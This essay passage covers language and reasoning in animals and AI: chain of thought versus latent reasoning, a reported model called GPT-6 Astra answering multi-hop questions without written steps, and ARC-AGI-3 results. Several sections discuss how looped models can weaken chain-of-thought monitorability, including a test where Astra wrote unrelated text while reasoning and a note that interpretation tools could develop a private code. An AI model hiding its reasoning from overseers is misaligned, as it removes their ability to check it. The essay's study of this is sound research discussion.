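Jays routinely store food in the wild, so this might be a narrow instinct. But in 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath found that ravens, which don't normally use tools in the wild, would choose a tool they could use to get food up to 17 hours later. Johan Lind showed in 2018 that a computer model of simple learning by association could produce similar behaviour, because the tool had already led to food in training. This casts doubt on whether the ravens imagined the future, but learning by association doesn't need language either.

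Learned symbols seem to help animals with some abstractions. Chimpanzees that have learned a token for "same" can match a pair of identical cups with a pair of identical shoes, even though the pairs have no object in common. Chimpanzees without such training usually fail. In 2015, Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that hooded crows could also match pairs this way after learning only to match items by colour, shape or number, which challenged the earlier view that this reasoning requires symbols.

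Exact numbers above three or four are a better candidate for an abstraction that people can learn only through symbols. Those symbols need not be words, since digits or tally marks may also work. Varley's three patients could still calculate after losing most of their language, but they had learned to count long before they lost it.

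## Do AI models reason better in words or in hidden states?

Researchers can test a language model somewhat as Varley and colleagues tested their patients, by comparing how well it answers with and without writing out its reasoning first. This tests language only as a medium for thinking, because the model has learned from text either way.

### Why written working helps

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a text lists a thousand swaps, such as the second cup with the fifth. A person can find the ball by following it one swap at a time. This is harder for a language model that has to answer immediately, because it has a fixed depth, which is the number of layers it runs one after another to produce a token. A network with 100 layers runs 100 steps in sequence, whether the list has ten swaps or ten thousand.

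Chain of thought avoids this limit. The model writes "now under cup 4", and this text enters the first layer on the next pass, so that pass only has to apply one more swap. With a thousand such notes, a 100-layer network can apply up to 100,000 layers in sequence.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much written steps add to what transformers, the type of network behind almost all large language models, can solve. If a widely believed conjecture about computation is right, no transformer that answers at once can solve the cup game for lists of every length, whatever its weights. A few written steps barely help. When the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length (about 10 steps for a thousand words and 20 for a million), they found no concrete problem that the steps make solvable.

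A transformer that writes one step per word of input can solve the cup game, and any other task that only requires tracking which of a fixed number of states something is in. If the number of steps can grow as some power of the input's length, such as its square or cube, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as a power of the input's length. One such problem is checking whether a network of one-way streets leads from one address to another.

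The proofs show what a transformer could do with the right weights, but not that training would find those weights. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large network so many times is probably impractical. The proofs also don't require the written steps to be in a human language. The tokens only have to record the state of a calculation so that a result from the last layer can get back to the first, and words are one way to do this.

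### One step at a time or many at once

Latent reasoning feeds hidden states, instead of words, back into the network. In a method called Coconut, the network's final hidden state becomes its next input. In recurrent depth, also called looping, the network runs the same layers several times before it produces any output.

Xu and Sato proved in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) that latent reasoning can need far fewer steps than chain of thought. For example, a knockout tennis tournament with 128 players has 127 matches but only seven rounds, because the matches in a round can take place at the same time. Chain of thought works through the matches one by one, which takes 127 steps, while latent reasoning can do a whole round at once and finish in seven. If the winner of each match instead stays on court to face the next challenger, every match has to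 wait for the one before, and latent reasoning also needs 127 steps.

This speed requires a network large enough to handle all the matches of a round together, and in Xu and Sato's proof the number of weights grows with the size of the whole problem. Each loop also recalculates the hidden states for the entire text, while a written step adds only one token. Xu and Sato argue that the two methods still take a similar time per step, because modern chips can do a lot of arithmetic at once.

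Chain of thought does better than latent reasoning at some kinds of estimation. For example, a hospital might want to know how many ways it can fill 50 shifts with 50 nurses, if each nurse can work only certain shifts. An exact count quickly becomes infeasible as the numbers grow, but random samples can give a good estimate. A language model normally picks its tokens partly at random, so its chain of thought can do this kind of sampling. Xu and Sato found that chain of thought can solve some problems of this kind that latent reasoning can't. However, the latent reasoning in their comparison makes no random choices, so the advantage comes from randomness and has little to do with words. An engineer could presumably add random numbers to a hidden state too.

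### Recurrent depth

The depth of a looped network is

*D* = *F* + *T* × *R*

where *F* is the number of layers that run once, *R* is the number of layers in the loop and *T* is the number of times the loop runs. A network with 10 ordinary layers and a 20-layer loop that runs four times has a depth of 90, but needs to store the weights of only 30 layers. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give some real examples. ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B-Thinking runs all of its 48 layers four times, for a depth of 192. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs 22 layers twice, for a depth of 44.

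In theory, loops could replace written steps entirely. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi et al., 2025) shows that a looped network can reproduce a chain of thought internally, using just one loop for each written step. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, October 2026) covers the cases between writing every step and writing none, with a network that writes one token for every *L* internal steps. A calculation that takes 12,000 tokens without looping would take 1,000 tokens with 12 loops, and the stretch of text the network has to look back over would also shrink by a factor of 12. The maximum *L* depends on how much memory the calculation needs.

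Zhou and Lu conclude that, in their construction, reasoning in words and reasoning in hidden states are the same computation carried out in different places. The number of tokens therefore doesn't show how much work the network did. This is a mathematical result, and they present its implications for real language models as untested conjectures.

One of those conjectures is that such reasoning would be hard for a network to learn. Training on text checks only the tokens that a network predicts, and with 12 loops per token, 11 of every 12 steps produce no token to check. Written reasoning has less of this problem because people have published many worked solutions.

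Extra loops don't automatically help, either. Wang and colleagues doubled the number of loops in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking from four, the default, to eight, which raised its depth from 192 to 384. In one set of tests, its average score rose only from 76.1 to 77.0 per cent, and the length of its written working hardly changed, at about 3,500 tokens. The questions came with hints, which may have masked some of the benefit.

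### How much a hidden state can hold

The usual argument for latent reasoning is that it can carry more information from one step to the next. If a model's vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, choosing one conveys at most log₂ 200,000, or about 17.6 bits. A hidden state of 8,192 16-bit numbers holds 131,072 bits, about 7,400 times as much. *What is neuralese?*, an online introduction that uses the common nickname for latent reasoning, says a model could in theory become much more capable if each step passed this much information to the next. It also says that nobody had really demonstrated the benefits when it was written.

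This calculation gives the amount of information a hidden state could hold, which may be far more than the network can use. A photograph of a chessboard can take up millions of bits, but a line of about 60 characters can record the position of every piece. The rest of the photograph doesn't help in choosing a move. Much of a hidden state is probably also of little use, because the last few binary digits of each number make little difference to the network's output and many of the numbers rise and fall together.

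The comparison also leaves out how much hidden information already passes from one step to the next. When a transformer processes a new token, each layer can look up what the same layer computed for earlier tokens. This information can get back to an earlier layer only through the written token. For example, if the network computes something in layer 80, later tokens can use it directly only from about layer 80 onwards.

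Ordinary language models can use many of their earlier hidden states as well as the text they have written. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes a comparison between these models and a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing thoughts down. The comparison slightly understates what the models have available, because such a person would have only the notes.

Some of the extra capacity is useful, though. At a fork in a maze, writing "left" commits the text to one path, while a hidden state can carry both possibilities forward. Xu and Sato cite work showing that Coconut can explore several lines of reasoning at once.

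### GPT-6 Astra

These questions became urgent in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Two days earlier, the news site The Information had reported, citing an anonymous source, that Astra uses recurrent depth (Hashim, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, 2026). According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), the loop makes up only part of the network, and the method can save computing power.

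Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny the report. He said that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model that OpenAI released in 2023. If so, Astra can do at most twice as many layers of computation as GPT-4 before it has to write something down. That is a small increase compared with a chain of thought, which can multiply the depth by thousands.

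Yet according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra seems to rely less on written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the reasoning it does write is shorter and less informative. Sometimes it writes almost nothing. In one test, OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else in its written reasoning. Astra described a ceramic mug and sunlight on a wooden desk, then answered correctly. The question mainly required recalling a fact, so Astra may not have needed any written steps.

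On harder problems, by contrast, when Astra writes at length, its written reasoning is mostly about as informative as its predecessor's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports no evidence that Astra can conceal its reasoning inside unrelated text. If a task requires a chain of thought, the reasoning still seems to appear there in readable form.

### Questions answered without working

In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Rohan Subramani (2026) tested how well Astra reasons without writing out steps. He initially suspected that Astra did well on existing tests because OpenAI had trained it on the same problems, so he wrote new questions. Each question required several "hops", where the answer to one part is needed for the next. The models had to answer immediately, and OpenAI's software reported zero reasoning tokens every time.

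One series of questions asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom a city's airport is named. Subramani made the question harder by describing the city, Belgrade, less and less directly:

| How the question identifies the city | Astra correct | GPT-5.6 Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
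| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The national capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" in place of Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models failed every time on a short coded message that came with a decoded example. He describes his study as unsystematic, and it has only 24 questions, but Astra's accuracy fell as the chain got longer, whereas someone working with pen and paper would only have to write another line for each added hop.

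Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, also found that Astra can solve complex reasoning tasks without a chain of thought, as Wang and colleagues report.

A broader comparison, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), used 37 sets of problems from an earlier study by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Without written reasoning, Astra scored 77 per cent on competition mathematics, while the earlier model GPT-5.5 scored 39. On ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids, Astra scored 55 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 1. But Astra solved only 31 per cent of the sudoku puzzles, compared with 25 for GPT-5.5, and only 15 per cent of the KenKen puzzles, which are similar but also involve arithmetic. Solving these puzzles often requires trying a number, working out what follows and going back if it fails, which is hard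 to do in one pass.

The researchers also tried to estimate Astra's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. They think its horizon without written steps is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. For comparison, Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 3.5 minutes on mathematics and found that time horizons were doubling every nine months. At that rate, the best models would have reached about 7 minutes when Astra came out.

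The estimate for Astra is shaky, however. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the sets, so the tests were too easy to show where it starts to fail. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of much longer problems and assumed that Astra would get all of them wrong. Without this assumption, the horizon for short answers is two and a half hours, with an enormous margin of error. A commenter objected that Astra might well solve some problems that take people more than two hours, and doubted that it has a well-defined horizon at all. The scores on individual tests seem more informative than the average, which obscures the difference between competition mathematics and sudoku.

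The same researchers found that meaningless text can help. When they added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by 12 percentage points. The network computes a separate hidden state for each extra token, so the numbers probably let it do more computation on the problem. The gain was small or absent on most of the other tests, and the score fell on one. Still, at least part of the benefit of writing can come from the extra computation, regardless of what the words mean.

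### Is looping the reason?

Subramani suspects that recurrent depth explains much of Astra's improvement. A network stores facts in its weights, and different layers may hold different facts. Suppose a network recalls the river in layer 60, but the layers that could recall the capitals along it come earlier. An ordinary network has already passed those layers, but a looped network runs them again and can then recall the capitals, so even two passes might help a lot with such questions.

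OpenAI instead attributes the change to Astra being more intelligent, according to Subramani. He finds this unsatisfying, since some specific mechanism must allow a network to do more steps in one pass. Wang and colleagues offer some support for OpenAI's view. They tested how often models' written reasoning reveals what determined their answers. The looped model Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 81 per cent under ordinary conditions, while comparable models without loops scored between 67 and 77. So looping doesn't necessarily stop a model from writing out its reasoning.

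Within a single model, though, more loops sometimes made a difference. The researchers gave a smaller version of Ouro a hint and asked it not to mention the hint. On logic problems, its score fell from 78 per cent with four loops to 42 per cent with eight, although five of the eight types of task showed no consistent decline. All these models are tiny compared with Astra. Settling the matter would require training two versions of a model like Astra, one with the loop and one without, which only a few companies could afford.

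### Turning hidden states into text

Researchers may be able to put into words the reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method using three copies of a language model. The first produces a hidden state while it reads text. Researchers train the second to describe that hidden state in words, and the third to rebuild it from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt state is to the original, the better the score.

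This works like checking a translation by having a second translator turn it back into the original language. If the rebuilt state is very close to the original, the description must have preserved most of what was in it. But the second and third copies are trained together, so they could in principle develop a private code that reads like ordinary English but means something else. A close match therefore doesn't prove that a person would understand the description correctly.

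If hidden states translate well into words, one reason may be that a model trained on text relies on concepts from language even when it reasons silently, much as Lupyan and colleagues suggest people do. However, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a model that does much of its reasoning without text might drift further from human patterns of thought, because text would no longer constrain it.

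### What words still offer

Written steps also help stop small errors from building up. Suppose that a hidden state represents the number 7 as 7.001, and that each step of a calculation makes the error 10 per cent larger. After 70 steps the value is about 7.79, which is closer to 8. A model that writes down "7" after every step starts each new step from exactly 7. The model may also round wrongly, write "8" and carry on from there, but the mistake is then written down, where the model or a person can find it.

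Hidden states don't have to drift, however. In Zhou and Lu's construction, the hidden state holds an exact symbol after every loop, so no error accumulates. A real network might learn to do something similar. Using a limited set of distinct symbols is what prevents the drift, and these could be digits or an invented code instead of words.

Text also takes up far less memory than hidden states. At 17.6 bits per token, a record of a million tokens takes up about 2.2 megabytes. Keeping one hidden state of 131,072 bits for each of those tokens would take about 16 gigabytes for a single layer. The newsletter Latent Space reports that OpenAI gave Astra an experimental feature for long tasks that lets it keep notes and search earlier parts of its work. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games, with software that preserved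 its reasoning between requests, and 62.7 per cent with the standard software. The two set-ups differed in other ways too, and the preserved reasoning was not in a form that users could read, so the result is better evidence that memory helps reasoning than that words do.

Another advantage of plain-language notes over stored hidden states is that other systems can read them. If a developer replaces a model halfway through a long project, the new model can continue from the old one's notes. Only the network that produced a hidden state, or one trained to interpret it, can use it, which also limits agents that try to exchange hidden states directly.

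## Can a machine become generally capable without learning from human language?

Astra can answer some hard questions without writing anything down, but only after learning from an enormous amount of text. Investors have bet large sums on opposite answers to whether a machine could become as capable without learning from human language. Some researchers expect machines to learn more from their own experience than from anything people have written. Others think that a machine can learn the discoveries of thousands of years through language, and that without it the machine would have to make most of them again.

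### The case for experience

In their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that a system that imitates people won't get far beyond what people already know. They also think developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the good human data in fields such as mathematics and science. They favour learning from experience because an agent that acts and observes the results produces its own data, which becomes more useful as the agent improves.

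Human ideas can also be wrong. Silver and Sutton suggest that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and that one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics, without any quantum physics. To get past this limit, a system has to make predictions, act on them and observe the results. They think it very unlikely that human language is the best medium for reasoning, and expect agents to find better ones. In a podcast interview the same year, Sutton called language a "small veneer" on an intelligence that people largely share with squirrels.

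But the agents in the essay would still deal with language. A user might ask one to improve their fitness, and the agent would turn that request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The agents could also read under the essay's proposal, since a web page is one more thing to observe. An agent that learns to read because reading earns it reward is learning from both experience and language, so the two approaches are less opposed than they sound.

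The essay's main example, AlphaProof, also used both human-written and machine-generated proofs. This DeepMind program, together with a geometry program, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated about 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker.

### What experience has produced so far

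Silver left DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning but has not yet shown a generally capable system. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion, Europe's largest ever seed investment, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply the chips for what it calls "superlearners", as Adshead (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*.

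The earlier work of its staff gives a better idea of what the method can do. Three of the six "cofounders" who joined in 2026 had worked on AlphaStar, which in 2019 reached the level of the best human players at the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated nearly a million recorded human games, and versions trained without them played far worse. The recordings contained no language but included strategies that people had taken years to find.

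Junhyuk Oh, who runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable, led a 2025 project that replaced a different piece of human knowledge, the rule by which an agent adjusts itself after a reward. Researchers normally write this rule by hand. Oh and his colleagues had a program adjust it according to how much reward agents earned with it in many different environments. The resulting rule beat the best hand-written ones on 57 Atari games and also worked on games that weren't used to develop it.

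Sutton has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he estimates that large language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep learning for as long as it runs. They want a network with a trillion weights that keeps learning on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

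Ordinary neural networks are bad at learning indefinitely. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained one on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, preserves the network's ability to learn by repeatedly resetting a few little-used parts to random values. A machine that keeps learning indefinitely would need something like this, though telling pictures apart is far from general capability.

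Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found AMI Labs, objects to relying on text because it contains so little about the physical world. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as the text a large language model learns from. Much of what a child sees is repetition, so the byte counts don't measure knowledge, but LeCun thinks a learner can use the repetition to work out how things behave.

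His group at Meta tested the idea with V-JEPA 2, a world model that learned from more than a million hours of video. During training, the software hides part of a video and the network predicts a numerical summary of the missing part, so it doesn't have to predict details such as the position of each leaf on a tree. The group then trained the network on 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements. To use it, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The program predicts the outcomes of many possible movements and picks the one that should bring the scene closest to the picture. In laboratories that weren't in the training data, robot arms using the system picked up and placed objects successfully 65 to 80 per cent of the time. Nobody had to describe the task in words, but monkeys can also move objects, so the result doesn't show that a machine can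 become generally capable without language.

### Discoveries that come with the vocabulary

Lupyan and colleagues expect a machine without language to be capable of things like moving cups. For abilities that humans share with other animals, they think pictures and sounds would mostly work better than text. They expect a machine without language to struggle with analogies, understanding other minds, and learning a wide range of skills unrelated to survival.

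The prediction rests on Lupyan and colleagues' view that people pass on discoveries through vocabulary. A child who learns the word "cousin", for example, learns a way of sorting relatives that nobody could discover by looking at their faces. Every language has thousands of such abstractions, so they regard language as a compressed model of the world as people see it.

They also point out that language models pick up abilities that many researchers had thought a learner needs before it can learn language. One is recognising that if "Mary loves John" makes sense, so does "John loves Mary". Another is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. An untrained network can do neither. But these models need vastly more language than any child hears, which suggests that they learn from it differently.

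The most direct test would be to train similar networks with and without language, then test both on the same non-linguistic tasks. Nobody seems to have done this at the scale of today's leading models, but results from some smaller systems partly answer the question.

The coloured-grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are close to analogies, because the same hidden rule connects every pair of grids in a puzzle. In 2025 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs these tests, gave its top paper award to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for a network with only 7 million weights. Trained on such puzzles and no text, it solved 45 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 but only 8 per cent of the harder ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program that uses no neural network. It searches for the short piece of code that best explains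 the grids, and it solved 13 per cent of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with about 30 seconds of computing per puzzle.

*Four Teams Break 85% on AI's Toughest Reasoning Test* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, had reached 36 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. A system built on a language model, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), scored 87 per cent on the same leaderboard. So a machine can solve some analogies without having learned a language, and small systems that do this are improving quickly. But they do nothing else, and people either trained them on this type of puzzle or built in the concepts they needed.

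In 2018 Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind found a similar result for modelling other minds. They trained a network on simulated agents that moved around a small grid towards objects they preferred. Sometimes an object moved while the agent couldn't see it. The network learned to predict that the agent would still head for the old position, which is in effect a false-belief test. The homesigners in Nicaragua had not learned to do this from a lifetime of watching people. However, the network was trained on a huge number of very simple episodes, and had to predict only where a dot would go next. Both results show that a machine can do these things to some extent without language, but Lupyan and colleagues predicted only that it would struggle.

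### Games without instructions

A test released in March 2026 comes closer to measuring general capability. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a collection of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no instructions on what the keys do or how to win. The designers also left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

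About 500 members of the public tried the games, and people could solve all of them, though not every player finished every level. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. An AI system that matches the baseline gets full marks for the level. If it needs more actions, its score is the baseline divided by its number of actions, squared, according to *Schema* (2026). A system that takes 40 actions where people take 20 therefore gets a quarter of the marks. Later levels count for more, and according to *VISTA* (2026), unfinished levels earn nothing. Blind trial and error therefore scores very poorly. At the launch, the leading AI models scored below 1 per cent.

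Programs without language had done better than language models in a 2025 preview of the test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* records that StochasticGoose, from the Swiss company Tufa Labs, came first with 12.58 per cent and completed 18 levels. It used a small image-processing network to learn during play which actions were likely to change the picture, and tried those first. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, scored 6.71 per cent.

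*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes another entry, which needed no training. The program draws a map of the game as it plays. Each picture it has seen is a point on the map, each action is a line from one picture to another, and the program heads for the nearest action it hasn't tried. It typically solved 30 of the 52 levels in six games. But the preview rules allowed up to 96,000 actions in a single game, and a program that explores this way scores poorly under the later system, which compares it with people.

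The best entries a year later all used language models. *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the three systems to which ARC Prize gave awards, the best that competitors had made public by the end of June 2026. Tufa Labs won again, but it had replaced its small image network with a language model with 27 billion weights, which plays by writing and running short programs. Tufa Labs found that the model did worse when given specially made tools. Faisal reports that the company went on to win the year's competition with 72.56 per cent.

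Frieder's system, which scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard, shows how such a model plays a game. It tries a few actions to test a guess about the rules, then records the result in a file of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. Its weights do not change during the game. The game gives it only the consequences of its own actions, so this is environment-responsive optimisation, but the system had already learned from human language.

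### Why Astra has two scores

The gap between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, comes mainly from the harness, the software that passes pictures and moves between the model and the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for different settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's features switched on |
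|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, Astra can take notes and read them at its next move, but it loses everything else it had worked out. The other harness preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the record gets too long, this harness condenses the older parts, a process called "compaction".

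Memory seems to explain most of the difference. With it, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every level of effort. It also used 49 per cent fewer tokens in the games it solved both with and without memory, presumably because it didn't have to work things out again. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the same problem. The standard harness discarded its reasoning after each action, and it scored just 7.8 per cent, according to the news site The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that, with retained reasoning and compaction turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

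ARC Prize still reports both scores because it wants to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and thinks a future general AI should manage with only its notes. But the people who set the baseline could remember their previous moves, so in that respect the higher score is the fairer comparison with humans. At maximum effort, with its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average, which it can't have done by trying everything.

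### Astra's notes

The notes that Astra kept in the standard harness are terse. One reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which is a plan to change, in a certain order, the two mechanisms drawn in colours 8 and 10. Another gives the turn, the player's coordinates, whether the player is carrying anything and which way it faces. ARC Prize calls this an algebraic shorthand that Astra made up as it went along, and found it more precise than other models' notes.

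So Astra can work out how an unfamiliar world behaves and describe it in symbols well enough to plan. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs symbolic world models, found this vindicating, but he also writes that nobody knows how robust the ability is (Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). Unlike most real situations, the games always respond to an action in the same way and have a definite end.

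Other models benefit from symbols too. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write the rules of each game as a computer program, which is made of exact symbols but isn't English. The model checked the program against everything that had happened so far and used it to plan. Its score on the 25 public games rose from 13 to 95 per cent, although the researchers replayed games with low scores at a higher effort setting and kept the better result.

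The notes don't show that Astra could have managed without learning from text. Its shorthand combines English verbs, map coordinates and programmers' habits, all of which people had already invented and written about. A system that had never read anything would have to invent its own notation, and no such system has yet done so on ARC-AGI-3.

### A lock with ten dials

A combination lock can illustrate why text might make such a difference to learning. Suppose the lock has ten dials, each numbered from 0 to 9, and a failed attempt shows only that the guess was wrong. There are 10¹⁰ possible combinations, so opening the lock takes about five billion attempts on average, or almost 160 years at one attempt per second.

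Now suppose that each dial clicks when it reaches the right number. A searcher can then solve the dials one at a time, with at most ten attempts each, so the lock opens within 100 attempts. If someone shares the combination, no search is needed. The message needs only log₂ 10¹⁰, or about 33 bits, far less than a text message can hold.

The clicks save nearly all of the work, and they aren't language. The most important factor is whether the environment gives feedback on how close an attempt came, and many environments do. In chess, losing a piece gives this kind of feedback long before the game is lost. Language helps most where there is no such feedback, or where each attempt is slow or dangerous, as in finding out which mushrooms are poisonous.

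Somebody also has to find the combination before a message can pass it on, so Silver and Sutton's argument and that of Lupyan and colleagues can both be right. Inherited language is a very efficient way to catch up with human knowledge, but going beyond that knowledge takes experiments.

### Letting a language model choose what to try

Language can also guide the search toward attempts worth making. Computer scientists have long used genetic algorithms to write programs, but most random changes break the program. If a program has five mistakes and a random edit has one chance in a thousand of fixing any given mistake, the chance that five edits will fix all of them is about one in 8 trillion.

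In "Evolution through Large Models" (2022), Joel Lehman and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model make the changes instead. The model had learned from programmers' edits to real code and their short descriptions of each edit's purpose. As the researchers planted more mistakes in a program, the success rate of random edits fell exponentially, while the language model's fell only gradually. They then used the model to design simulated walking robots. It produced hundreds of thousands of working programs from a few simple ones, even though the original model had not seen this kind of task in training.

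AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies the same method to open problems. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini models read some of the best programs so far, with their scores, and propose changes. The software tests each new program and adds the good ones to the collection. In tests on more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75 per cent of the time and improved on it about 20 per cent of the time.

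One of AlphaEvolve's results allows a comparison with search that uses no language. Multiplying two 4-by-4 tables of numbers takes 64 multiplications by the usual method and 49 by a method from 1969. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a descendant of AlphaZero that used no language, found a way to do it with 47, but only in a restricted arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 that works for ordinary numbers as well as complex ones. Three years of other progress separate the two programs, so language can't account for all of the improvement. AlphaTensor had also done very well without language, by treating the search for methods as a game.

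In 2025, Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues tested verbal feedback against reward more directly with GEPA, a method for improving a language model's prompt, the written instructions it receives. The model attempts a few tasks, and a language model reads a record of what happened, including any error messages, describes what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. GEPA keeps the new prompt if it does better, along with a variety of prompts that each do best on some of the tasks. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that uses only scores. The model answers a question several times, and GRPO adjusts the model's weights to make the answers with above-average scores more likely.

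With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA scored about 6 percentage points higher than GRPO on average across six sets of tasks, and needed up to 35 times fewer attempts. On questions that require facts from several documents, the model got 62 per cent right with GEPA and 43 per cent with GRPO. But on competition mathematics, it got 32 per cent right with GEPA and 38 per cent with GRPO.

These results show that a score leaves out a lot of useful information, but they don't isolate the effect of words. GEPA's largest gains came on two sets of tasks where the feedback named the documents that the model had failed to find. In the lock analogy, GEPA received feedback on which dials were wrong, while GRPO received only a score for the whole attempt. The methods also differ in that GEPA changes a prompt and GRPO changes the model's weights. Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the two approaches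 are compatible, since one version used both written notes made during each game and weights improved beforehand by reinforcement learning.

GEPA also depends on a model that can already read. An error message such as "division by zero in line 12" contains far more information than a score, but only a system that already has the concepts of division and a line of code can use that information. A network that has learned nothing from people would have to learn what the message means by trial and error.

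## When is it worth an agent's while to send a message?

An error message is useful to a programmer only if it changes what the programmer does next. The same is true of any message to any agent, which gives a way to calculate when a message is worth sending.

### The value of information

*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes the value of information as the benefit of learning how an uncertain matter turns out before having to choose. For an agent that cares about its average result, this is

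*E*[max *U*] − max *E*[*U*]

where *U* is how good the result is, max means picking the best action and *E* means taking the average over everything that might be the case. The first term is the average result for an agent that learns the facts and then chooses. The second is the average result of the best choice it can make without them.

Suppose a driver can take a motorway that is 20 minutes faster than the back road on a clear day but 40 minutes slower in a jam, which happens one day in four. Without traffic news, taking the motorway saves her 5 minutes on average (¾ × 20 − ¼ × 40). If she hears the news first, she can take the back road when there is a jam, and she saves 15 minutes on average. The news is worth 10 minutes, so a three-minute phone call to get it leaves her 7 minutes better off on average. If the back road is closed, the news is worth nothing, because she will take the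 motorway whatever she hears.

None of this depends on how clever the driver is. A superintelligent driver would also gain 10 minutes from the news, unless it could work out from other evidence whether there was a jam.

A sender benefits from a message only through what the receiver does. A message is therefore worth sending if it improves the receiver's later choices, judged by the sender's goals, by enough to outweigh the drawbacks of sending it. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) say these drawbacks include the bandwidth the message uses, the work of composing it and the risk that a competitor learns something from it.

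### Two doors

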